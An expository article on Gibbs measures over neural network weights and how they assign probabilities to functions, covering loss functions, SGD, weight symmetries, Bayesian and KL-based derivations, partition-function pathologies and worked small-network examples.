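# Gibbs measures over neural network weights, and which functions they make likely

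## Networks, losses and the functions that weights compute

A Gibbs measure over a neural network's weights is a probability distribution in which a setting of the weights becomes exponentially less probable as its error on the training data rises. Many settings can compute the same function, so the measure also gives each function a probability, which is the total probability of the settings that compute it. Theorists study these probabilities because they may explain why large networks, which could fit their training data in many ways, often learn functions that also predict well on new data.

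### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. It is built from neurons, or units. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a unit as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. From here on, weights include biases, and w denotes the complete list. Each setting of w is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight.

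A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to write out:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(u₁x + c₁) + a₂ ReLU(u₂x + c₂)

The network has six weights. With u₁ = 1, c₁ = 0, a₁ = 1 for the first unit and u₂ = 1, c₂ = −1, a₂ = −1 for the second, the output is a ramp that is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. Other settings of the weights give other functions.

### Training data, loss and gradient descent

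Training starts from n examples, each an input x with the desired output y. CIFAR-10, a standard collection in this literature, has 60,000 small photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers train on part of such a collection and hold back the rest as test data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the underlying assumption that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Under this assumption, the error rate on the test data estimates the chance of a mistake on a new input. A network generalises well if it does about as well on new inputs as on the training examples.

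The training loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on the n training examples, on average. For numerical outputs the usual choice is squared error:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f_w(xᵢ))²

For classification the network outputs a probability for each possible label, and the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, also known as cross-entropy:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A network that gives the correct label probability 0.9 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.105 on that example. The loss rises to 0.693 at probability 0.5 and to 4.61 at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

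Under Gaussian noise, squared error is a negative log-likelihood, up to scaling and an additive constant. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) derives this for a linear model, and the algebra is the same for a network. Suppose that each y equals f_w(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The negative log-density of y is then (y − f_w(x))²/(2s²) plus a term that does not involve w. Minimising squared error therefore means choosing the weights that make the observed outputs most probable. For either kind of data, if L is the average negative log-likelihood, exp(−nL(w)) is the probability (or density) that the network assigns to all n training outputs together. This identity later connects Gibbs measures with Bayesian inference.

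Stochastic gradient descent, SGD, is the standard way to lower the loss. It repeats one update:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L_B(w_old)

Here B is a small random batch of training examples, L_B is the average loss on that batch, ∇L_B is its gradient (the direction in weight space in which L_B rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, and the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the squared error is (w − 1)² and its gradient is 2(w − 1). Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, w moves to 0.2, then to 0.36, and approaches 1 with further steps. In a real network, the gradient has one component for each weight. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw a batch, average the gradients over its examples, update the weights, and repeat.

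Practitioners draw the initial weights w at random, usually from a Gaussian centred on zero. A distribution like this over weights, fixed before any data are used, is called the prior. Two training runs on the same data start from different weights and process batches in a different order, so they can end at different functions.

### Many weight settings, one function

The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each weight setting to its function. This map is many-to-one, and the ramp network shows two reasons why.

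Swapping the two hidden units gives the first the weights (1, −1, −1) and the second the weights (1, 0, 1). The network then adds the same two terms in the other order, so its output is unchanged for every x, but the list of six numbers is different and is therefore another point in weight space. Doubling u₁ and c₁ and halving a₁ also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). Any positive factor works in place of 2, so a whole curve of weight settings computes the ramp.

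Both operations work in larger networks. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! relabellings and d independent scaling factors for a layer of d hidden units. For 512 units, 512! has more than 1,100 digits. Swapping units works with any activation function that the units of a layer share, while rescaling works only with ReLU and related functions. For the S-shaped tanh activation, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) instead lists a sign change, in which flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the output the same.

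ReLU networks have further redundancies, and these matter more for the probability of functions because they can leave more weights free when a function needs fewer units. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two of them to build networks with identical outputs. One can add a unit with zero outgoing weight and any incoming weights, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. In the two-unit network, the function ReLU(x) needs only one unit, so a₂ can be zero while u₂ and c₂ take any values. Together with the scaling factor of the first unit, this leaves three numbers free. The ramp needs both units, so only their two scaling factors are free.

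*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) classifies the symmetries of shallow networks with ReLU units. Earlier techniques needed a smooth (analytic) activation function, so they did not apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Ramakrishnan instead uses that corner in the proof.

A random draw of six real weights has probability zero of producing exactly the ramp or exactly ReLU(x), so experimenters use a coarser definition of "the same function". *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) studies two-class problems and identifies a function with the labels that the network gives on a fixed, finite set of inputs. With 100 test inputs, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ functions that agree on the training set, and each can occupy a region of weight space with nonzero volume. The drawback is that two networks that agree on those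 100 inputs count as one function even if they disagree elsewhere.

### The puzzle of generalisation

Suppose the two-unit network has only two training examples, with output 0 at x = 0 and output 1 at x = 1. The ramp fits both exactly, as do ReLU(x) and the tent-shaped function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, the three functions predict 1, 2 and 0, respectively. All three have zero training loss, so the loss is no basis for choosing between them.

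Large networks are in the same position on a vast scale, yet the functions that training finds often do well on test data. One classical explanation would be that the networks cannot express very many functions. Statistical learning theorists have proved that if a class of functions has low capacity (roughly, little ability to fit arbitrary data), then with enough examples the training error of every member is close to its true error. Modern networks have too many weights for this theorem to help directly, but perhaps SGD reaches only a small part of what the network can express.

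Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one. They then trained standard networks with the same SGD settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels even though these had no relation to the images. The table gives their results without random cropping of images or a penalty on large weights, two techniques usually used to improve generalisation. Random guessing among the ten classes is right 10% of the time.

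| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

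Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. The aids to generalisation improved the small Inception network's accuracy, but not by enough to explain its generalisation. It scored 89.05% on true labels with both aids and 85.75% without them.

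The result rules out the explanation that networks generalise because SGD can reach only a low-capacity class of functions. If that were so, training error would be close to true error, which is about 90% on random labels, but training error was close to zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the functions training can reach do not form a simple class. They add that the theorems still hold, because low capacity is a condition for a guarantee of generalisation, and a network can generalise without that guarantee.

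It is easy to prove that networks can have enough weights to memorise their training data. Zhang and colleagues construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that can produce any outputs on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. Such a network can use d weights to project the inputs onto distinct points on a line, and give each example its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that example's position. The outgoing weights can then be set in order along the line, each making the output right at the next example, because the units for later examples are still off there and don't affect the output. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 103,072 weights, a fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

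The same architecture and optimiser produce a useful classifier on one set of labels and a useless one on another. Even with the true labels, many functions fit the training images and fail on the test images, but training ends at others instead. To explain this preference, Zhang and colleagues looked to SGD, and showed that for linear models it picks the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues attributed the preference to the parameter-function map. If some functions occupy far more of weight space than others, almost any search that ends at a good fit may tend to find them.

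### Three meanings of "the probability of a function"

To test the second idea one has to say what it means for a function to be probable, and the literature has three answers.

The prior probability P(f) is the chance that weights drawn from the prior, before any training, compute the function f. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times, though even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve.

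A second probability accounts for the training data by reweighting the prior according to the loss. The Gibbs measure does this with a factor that falls exponentially as the loss rises. The limiting case is guess and check, which draws weights from the prior, discards them unless they fit every training example, and returns the function computed by the weights that are kept. This does not change the ratios of the prior probabilities among the functions that fit. If only three functions fit, with prior probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, guess and check returns them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

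The third probability is how often repeated training runs end at f. Mingard and colleagues measured it by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from independent random starts, stopping each when it had no errors on the training set, and counting how often each function appeared. This frequency can depend on the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and when training stops. The other two probabilities do not involve SGD, so they depend on none of these.

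The definitions don't require the three to agree. For example, suppose a network has a single weight with a uniform prior between 0 and 10. The loss is zero for weights from 1 to 2, where the network computes f, and from 8 to 8.5, where it computes g. The loss peaks at 3 and, outside the two zero-loss intervals, slopes down towards the interval on the same side of the peak. The prior probabilities are 0.1 for f and 0.05 for g, so guess and check returns f two times out of three. Gradient descent with small steps moves downhill, so it finds f only from starts below 3, which is three runs in ten. It finds g more often, even though f has the larger volume of fitting weights, because more starting weights lead downhill to g.

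Experiments have tested whether real networks behave like this. Mingard and colleagues report that training frequencies correlate closely with loss-weighted probabilities on several small tasks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, find that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows, so the answer may depend on the amount of training data.

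## How a Gibbs measure turns a loss into probabilities

Guess and check discards a weight setting that gets one training example wrong, just as it discards one that gets every example wrong. A Gibbs measure grades the settings instead. It multiplies the prior density of each setting w by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the training loss grows:

p(w) = prior(w) exp(−b L(w)) / Z

The positive number b is the inverse temperature. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one:

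Z = ∫ prior(w) exp(−b L(w)) dw

To get the probability of a region of weight space, one integrates over that region alone and divides by Z.

The lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (Grant, Nestler and colleagues, 2022) derive this formula from guess and check by replacing the factor of 0 for a mistake with a factor that falls exponentially with the error. Each mistake then lowers a weight setting's probability, but never to 0. Multiplying the factors for all the examples adds their errors in the exponent, and this sum is the training loss.

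The formula comes from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann found it in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium, and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed its general form in 1902. A physical state with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. For a network, the loss replaces the energy and b replaces 1/kT, so a small b corresponds to a high temperature. Mathematicians also use "Gibbs measure" for systems with infinitely many parts, which need a more elaborate definition, but the formula above is enough for a network because it has finitely many weights.

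A gas reaches this distribution by exchanging heat with its surroundings. The formula for weights involves no such process, and Grant and colleagues remark that it arises without any particular algorithm for exploring weight space. (Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent, is the closest analogue of the heat exchange.)

### From losses to odds and back

Dividing the probability densities of two weight settings removes Z:

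p(w₁)/p(w₂) = [prior(w₁)/prior(w₂)] × exp(−b (L(w₁) − L(w₂)))

Suppose two weight settings have equal prior density and average losses of 0.10 and 0.12. At b = 1000, the log-odds in favour of the first are 1000 × 0.02 = 20, so the odds are e²⁰, or about 485 million to one. At b = 10, the log-odds are 0.2 and the odds are about 1.22 to one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, interpret the scaled loss difference as a log Bayes factor, the amount by which the data shift the log-odds from their prior value.

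Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but sampling algorithms need only ratios like the one above. In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) use one such algorithm, hybrid Monte Carlo, on networks with one hidden layer. It uses the gradient of the loss to propose a distant weight setting, then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with a probability chosen so that the sampled settings follow the Gibbs measure in the long run.

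At b = 0 the loss has no effect and the measure is the prior. As b grows, the measure concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. If L counts mistakes and some weights with positive prior probability make none, the limit is exactly guess and check. Cross-entropy gives a different limit, because two networks that both classify every example correctly can still differ in loss. If one gives each correct label probability 0.99 and the other 0.90, then at b = 100 the loss favours the first by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Zambon and colleagues therefore call a solution "typical" only if it is drawn uniformly from all the weight settings that classify the training data correctly, and regard solutions found by minimising another loss as atypical.

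The link between losses and probabilities also runs in the other direction. Take any probability density p that is positive exactly where the prior is, and define

L(w) = −(1/b) log(p(w)/prior(w))

Substituting this L into the Gibbs formula gives p, with Z = 1. Adding a constant to L changes Z but not p, so p determines the loss up to a constant. Almost any distribution over weights is therefore a Gibbs measure for some loss, including the distribution of weights at the end of SGD if it has a density that is positive wherever the prior is. The informative claim would be that the loss recovered in this way is the training loss.

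The same algebra lets one move factors between the prior and the loss. Zambon and colleagues combine a Gaussian prior with the training loss into a single energy, L(w) + (λ/2)|w|², and multiply all of it by the inverse temperature β, so their prior has variance 1/(βλ). With λ = 0.01, the variance is 100 at β = 1 and 1 at β = 100. Lowering the temperature therefore narrows the prior as well as penalising the loss more heavily. With a fixed prior, it would change only the loss factor, so two experiments that both lower the temperature can be changing different things.

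### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights after one has seen the data:

P(w | data) = prior(w) P(data | w) / P(data)

If L is the average negative log-likelihood, then P(data | w) = exp(−nL(w)). Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives the Gibbs measure with b = n, and Z becomes P(data), the probability of the observed outputs under the prior. Statisticians call this the evidence or marginal likelihood. For squared error with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the Bayesian value of b is n/(2s²), or 50n if s = 0.1.

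This derivation assumes that the network assigns a probability to every possible output, that outputs are independent given the inputs and weights, and that the prior expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. Under these assumptions, p(w) is a degree of belief. The assumption about the prior is hard to justify for neural networks, because practitioners choose the initial weight distribution largely to make training work.

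Grant and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, from an error function to a likelihood. They require that minimising the total error always maximise the likelihood, and deduce that the likelihood of one example must be exp(−βE)/z(β), where E is the error on that example and z(β) is a normalising factor. They write this factor as a function of β alone, which is correct for squared error because the integral of exp(−β(y − f)²) over y is √(π/β) for any network prediction f. For other losses, the factor can depend on the weights, and then it doesn't cancel in Bayes' rule.

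*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) proves that a Gibbs measure is an ordinary Bayesian posterior if and only if multiplying exp(−bL) by some factor that depends only on the data gives a probability distribution over the possible data for every w.

- *Counting mistakes* passes. Let L be the fraction of misclassified examples among K classes, and let η = b/n. For each example, the factors for the K possible labels add up to 1 + (K − 1)e^(−η), whichever label the network predicts. The Gibbs measure is therefore the posterior of a model in which the true label equals the prediction with a fixed probability and is otherwise random. For ten classes and η = 5, that probability is about 94%.
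- *Squared error* passes at every b, because changing b only changes the assumed noise level.
- *Cross-entropy* passes at b = n and in general fails elsewhere. Take one example with two possible labels, and set b = 2, which squares the probabilities. Three networks that give the labels probabilities (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) then have totals of 0.82, 0.50 and 0.82. No reweighting of the two labels makes all three totals equal to one.

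Statisticians call the distributions in the last case tempered posteriors when L is a negative log-likelihood. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) uses them because giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule can make conclusions more robust when the model is wrong. The paper's normalising factor also depends on the parameters, except at the Bayesian temperature.

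A more serious failure occurs when the weights include the noise level. McAlinn and Takanashi consider outputs y with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ, and the loss Σ y²/(2σ²). This loss omits the n log σ term found in a Gaussian log-likelihood. It falls whenever σ grows, so the factor exp(−bL) keeps increasing with σ, even when the observed outputs are all close to zero.

### The derivation from a trade-off with the prior

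The second derivation needs no likelihood. Suppose one chooses a probability distribution q over weights, and wants a low average loss without moving far from the prior. The usual measure of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ prior) = ∫ q(w) log(q(w)/prior(w)) dw

The KL divergence of q from the prior is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the prior. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* using Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Let r = q/prior. The divergence is the average under the prior of r log r, which is strictly convex in r. The average of r is 1, so the divergence is at least 1 × log 1 = 0. Equality requires r to be constant, which means q = prior. The proof works for any two probability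 distributions.

The Gibbs measure minimises

F(q) = E_q[L] + (1/b) KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q[L] is the average loss of weights drawn from q. To see this, take logarithms in the definition of p and solve for the loss:

L(w) = −(1/b) log(p(w)/prior(w)) − (1/b) log Z

Substitute this into F. The prior cancels, and the result is

F(q) = (1/b) KL(q ‖ p) − (1/b) log Z

The last term is the same for every q. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so p is the unique minimiser. Bissiri and colleagues derive this result from essentially the same identity. The minimum value is −(1/b) log Z, which is the free energy divided by b.

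To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the two weight settings with losses 0.10 and 0.12 each have prior probability one half, and let b = 10. Putting all the probability on the better setting gives F = 0.10 + (log 2)/10 = 0.1693, while keeping the prior's even split gives 0.1100. The Gibbs measure assigns probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers F to 0.1095. At b = 1000, the penalty for moving away from the prior is a hundred times smaller, and nearly all the probability goes to the better setting.

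The derivation assumes that a distribution's loss is its average loss and that the KL divergence is the right penalty. Changing the divergence or its direction changes the solution. Perlaza and colleagues also treat the problem with the arguments reversed, KL(prior ‖ q). The solution is then proportional to prior(w)/(c + L(w)) for a suitable constant c, so probability falls as the reciprocal of c + L(w) rather than exponentially with the loss.

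Two arguments single out the KL penalty in the first form. Bissiri and colleagues require coherence, which means that updating on one batch of data and then another must give the same result as updating on both together. The exponential form has this property because multiplying two exponentials adds their losses, but only if each example has a fixed weight, which makes b proportional to n. With b fixed, updating on two halves of a data set in turn would give twice the inverse temperature of a single update on the whole. McAlinn and Takanashi add a separability requirement, under which the chosen distribution must split into independent parts whenever the problem does. They show that, within a broad family of penalties called f-divergences, only multiples of the KL divergence satisfy this requirement.

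The same trade-off appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of randomly drawn predictors. These bounds can hold without a likelihood model (*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026).

### What the probabilities mean without a likelihood

When the loss is not a log-likelihood, the two camps agree on the formula but disagree about its meaning. Bissiri and colleagues still consider it a valid update of belief. The belief is about which parameter value would minimise the average loss on data from the unknown source, and one can hold it without a model of how the data arise. McAlinn and Takanashi reply that conditional belief requires a joint probability model for parameters and data. They call the Gibbs measure in this case a "decision posterior", meaning a rule for choosing parameters at random, and regard the prior as a default rule instead of an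 opinion. They also show that this reading needs the penalty, because under the standard axioms of expected utility, whenever a best rule exists, always picking a single best parameter value does equally well, so a spread-out distribution needs some further justification.

For neural networks, the belief reading is also difficult because the minimiser is not unique. Swapping hidden units or rescaling their weights gives other settings with the same loss, so there is no single "true" w to hold beliefs about. One can still use the Gibbs measure to weigh low loss against prior probability without adopting either reading.

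The disagreement affects how Z can be used. Adding a constant c to the loss leaves p unchanged but multiplies Z by exp(−bc). At b = 1000, a shift of 0.02 changes Z by a factor of 485 million. When the loss comes from a log-likelihood and the temperature is the Bayesian one, the loss can't be shifted, because Z is the probability of the data. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that, outside this case, the ratio of two models' Z values is not evidence for either model. Setting each model's lowest loss to zero removes the ambiguity, but it also removes the information about which model fits better. Comparisons between regions of one model's weight space are unaffected, because the constant cancels.

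The choice of b also needs a justification when no likelihood fixes it. Bissiri and colleagues suggest, as one option, choosing b so that b times the average loss from the data equals the average loss from the prior, measured as the log-ratio of the prior's peak density to its density at a random draw from it. For the mean of a population with variance σ², squared error and a Gaussian prior, this gives each observation the weight 1/(2σ²), the same as Bayes' rule gives under Gaussian noise. But for N independent Gaussian weights, the prior's average loss is N/2, so the rule can give very large values of b for a modern network.

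Grant and colleagues examine how the weight β on each squared error affects a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance σ². In the limit of many examples, training error falls steadily as β rises. The error on new data, which they measure by negative log-likelihood, is smallest when β equals 1/(2σ²). The model underfits if β is lower than this and fits the noise if β is higher.

The symbols multiply different quantities in different papers, so comparing results requires some care. Statisticians often call the factor in the exponent a "learning rate", but it is unrelated to the step size of SGD.

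| Work | Loss in the exponent | Factor in front of it | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | average over m examples | βm | βm |
| Perlaza and colleagues | average over n examples | 1/λ | 1/λ |
| McAlinn and Takanashi | sum over n examples | η | ηn |
| Zambon and colleagues | sum over P examples | β | βP |
| Sun and colleagues | negative log-likelihood of all the data | β | βn |

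### When the partition function is infinite

Both derivations require Z to be finite. A proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, guarantees this for any nonnegative loss, because exp(−bL) is then at most 1 and so is Z. Without a prior, if all of weight space is treated as equally likely, Z can be infinite.

A uniform reference measure over the whole line sometimes gives a valid Gibbs measure. For a single weight with L(w) = w², the integral of exp(−bw²) is √(π/b), and the Gibbs measure is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2b). If the network has a second weight that does not affect the loss, the integral is multiplied by the length of that weight's range, which is infinite. Perlaza and colleagues, who allow infinite reference measures, show that a solution exists only under a condition on Z. They also show that the KL divergence of a Gaussian relative to the uniform measure on the line falls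 without limit as the Gaussian widens. In a flat direction, widening q lowers this divergence without changing the expected loss, so F has no minimum.

ReLU networks have flat regions of this kind. One example is f(x) = a ReLU(vx), trained with squared error on the single example x = 1, y = 1. For positive v, the loss is (av − 1)², which is zero along the curve av = 1. For negative v, the output is 0, so the loss is 1 over half of the (a, v) plane.

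Let the prior be uniform on the square where both weights lie between −R and R, and set b = 10. The half with negative v, where the unit is switched off, has area 2R², and every point in it has the factor e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so its integral grows as R². The integral over the other half grows only like the logarithm of R, because the strip of good weights around the curve becomes thin. Weights that switch the unit off have a total probability of about 0.35% when R = 10 and about 92% when R = 1000. For any fixed b, their share approaches 100% as R increases, so widening the uniform prior without limit puts all the probability on weights that ignore the training example.

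### Why the loss landscape is not enough

A change of variable shows that the loss alone does not determine the probability or volume of valleys in the loss landscape over weight space, although researchers often speak of both.

Suppose a network has one weight w between −1 and 1, and a programmer stores its cube root u instead, so that w = u³. The network can still compute the same functions, and each has the same loss as before. If w is uniform, the probability that |w| is below 0.001 is 0.001. If u is uniform, that probability is 0.1, because |w| is below 0.001 exactly when |u| is below 0.1.

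Whether w or u is uniform can reverse a conclusion about which weights are likely. Let the loss be 0.01 lower inside the interval |w| < 0.001 than outside it, and let b = 500. The Gibbs factor then multiplies the interval's odds by e⁵, or about 148. The interval has probability 0.13 if w is uniform and 0.94 if u is uniform. At b = 1000, its probability exceeds 0.95 under both choices. A large enough b can therefore overcome the prior when the losses differ, but not when they are equal, as they are among weight settings that all fit the training data perfectly.

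Changing coordinates leaves probabilities unchanged if one also converts the prior. If u is uniform, w has density |w|^(−2/3)/6, and the interval has probability 0.1 in either coordinate. Perlaza and colleagues make this clear by writing the Gibbs formula as the ratio of p to the reference measure, exp(−bL)/Z, which contains no coordinates. The choice of coordinates matters when someone calls a prior "uniform" or compares volumes without saying which variables are meant. It also affects which weights are "most probable", since the density of w has an infinite peak at zero while the density of u is flat.

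For a given b, the loss landscape determines how strongly the data change the prior odds between two weight settings, but the resulting odds also depend on the prior. This matters for the volume hypothesis because volume is defined only relative to a stated measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* presents the hypothesis as the idea that the architecture gives simple functions more volume in parameter space and that the optimiser samples low-loss weights in a volume-sensitive way.

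A computer stores each weight as one of finitely many floating-point numbers, so one can define probabilities by counting these numbers, but this is also a choice of prior. The essay *my impression of singular learning theory* uses a discrete model of this kind, where counting replaces the more delicate treatment of volume that smooth weight spaces need. Standard 32-bit numbers are much denser near zero, and about 92% of those between −1 and 1 have absolute value below 0.001. The event with probability 0.001 or 0.1 under the two uniform priors therefore has probability of about 0.92 under counting.

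For classical particles, the natural reference measure is uniform over positions and momenta, because the laws of motion preserve it. Gradient descent does not preserve volume in weight space, and the usual reference measure for networks is the Gaussian distribution from which their initial weights are drawn. This choice has the advantage of matching how training starts, but changing the initial variance or the parametrisation gives a different Gibbs measure for the same loss.

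## From probabilities of weights to probabilities of functions

The Gibbs measure reweights functions by their loss, just as it reweights weight settings. To see this, add up the Gibbs probability of all the settings that compute a given function f:

P_b(f) = (1/Z) ∫ prior(w) exp(−b L(w)) dw, taken over the w that compute f

All these settings have the same training loss, since the loss depends on the weights only through the function. Call this loss L(f). The factor exp(−b L(f)) is then a constant and comes out of the integral, which leaves the prior probability of f:

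P_b(f) = P(f) exp(−b L(f)) / Z

Z is the same partition function as before, but one can now compute it as a sum over functions, Σ P(f) exp(−b L(f)). It cancels when one compares two functions f and g:

P_b(f)/P_b(g) = [P(f)/P(g)] × exp(−b (L(f) − L(g)))

The architecture, weight symmetries and initial distribution affect these odds only through P(f)/P(g), and the training data affect them only through the two losses.

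### A network with nine weight settings

The network f(x) = w₁w₂x has two weights, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, and all nine settings are equally likely. Its function is a straight line through the origin with slope w₁w₂. Five settings have at least one weight equal to 0, so they give slope 0. Slope 1 comes from (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and slope −1 from (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

With squared error and the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the three slopes have losses 1, 0 and 4. Their Gibbs probabilities are proportional to 5e^(−b), 2 and 2e^(−4b).

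| Slope | P(f) | Training loss | b = 0.5 | b = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/9 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 2/9 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

At b = 0.5, the most probable function is the flat line (slope 0), which misses the training example. Slope 1 fits the example perfectly, but its prior probability is only two-fifths that of slope 0. It becomes more probable than slope 0 when e^b exceeds 2.5.

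The most probable weight setting does not always compute the most probable function. At b = 0.5, each setting with slope 1 has probability 0.19 and each setting with slope 0 has probability 0.11, but the flat line is still the most probable function because five settings compute it. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that the usual training objective with a penalty on large weights is optimized by the most probable weights, although the function makes the predictions.

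If the training example is instead x = 0, y = 0, every line through the origin fits it, so all three losses are zero and the odds stay at 5:2:2 for every b. Repeating the example any number of times would not change the odds. Changing it to x = 0, y = 1 would not change them either, because every line through the origin misses that point by the same amount.

Under the Gibbs measure, two functions with equal training loss keep their prior odds relative to each other at every temperature, even if they differ on new inputs. Guess and check is the special case in which the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit every example and 0 for the rest.

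The result holds only if nothing else in the exponent depends on the weights. A penalty on large weights breaks this condition, but one can move the penalty into the prior. In the nine-setting network, the factor exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)) is 1 at (0, 0), e^(−1) at the other four settings with slope 0, and e^(−2) at the remaining four settings. This raises the prior odds of slope 0 against slope 1 from 2.5 to about 9.1. If b multiplies the penalty too, as in the energy that Zambon and colleagues use, these odds change with the temperature even when the training losses are equal.

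### Microstates and macrostates

Ege Erdil's essay *my impression of singular learning theory* presents the same identity in the language of thermodynamics. A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate specifies only overall properties such as pressure and temperature, which a huge number of microstates share. Erdil treats weight settings as microstates and functions as macrostates. Since a computer has finitely many weight settings, he can define the complexity of a function by counting:

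c(f) = −log(number of settings that compute f / number of all settings)

If all settings are equally likely, c(f) is −log P(f), and the identity becomes

P_b(f) ∝ exp(−(b L(f) + c(f)))

The most probable function is therefore the one with the smallest sum of scaled loss and complexity. In the nine-setting network, the complexity c is log(9/5) = 0.59 for slope 0 and log(9/2) = 1.50 for slope 1, a difference of 0.92. In the first example, the loss of slope 1 is lower by 1, so the two slopes are equally probable when b = 0.92.

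Erdil calls c a complexity because of how many stored bits a function needs. Suppose that a network computes f whenever k particular bits of its weights have the right values, whatever the other bits are. A fraction 2^(−k) of all settings then compute f, so c(f) = k log 2. Functions that need few bits leave the rest free to vary, and many settings compute them. (Whether c agrees with other notions of simplicity is a further question.)

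One reader of the essay asked how anyone could compute c(f), since it depends on details of floating-point arithmetic. Erdil conceded that the discrete version is less convenient for calculation, but argued that engineers keep lowering the numerical precision of networks, so an explanation of generalisation should not depend on weights being continuous.

Erdil also assumes that SGD reaches each function with its Gibbs probability, which the identity does not imply. The identity also does not determine which of the weight settings that compute f is most likely. Erdil and his readers disagreed about whether that matters.

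### When every function has probability zero

With continuous weights, a single function usually has probability zero. Let w₁ and w₂ in f(x) = w₁w₂x be uniform between −1 and 1. The settings that give any one nonzero slope, such as 0.5, lie on a curve in the plane, and those that give slope 0 lie on the two axes. Neither the curve nor the axes have any area, so every slope has P(f) = 0 and the ratio P(f)/P(g) is undefined. There are exceptions. For example, a ReLU unit can be off for all the inputs of interest throughout a region of weight space, so the zero function on those inputs can have positive probability.

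Mingard and colleagues use a coarser definition, in which a function is a list of labels on a fixed set of inputs. This makes the probabilities large enough to estimate by sampling.

Coarse-graining can break the derivation above, however, because two networks with the same labels can have different losses. To see this, give the nine-setting network label 1 if its output at x = 1 is positive and label 0 otherwise. Label 0 then covers slopes 0 and −1, whose losses on the example (1, 1) are 1 and 4. A more general formula still holds:

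P_b(f) = P(f) × E[exp(−b L(w)) | f] / Z

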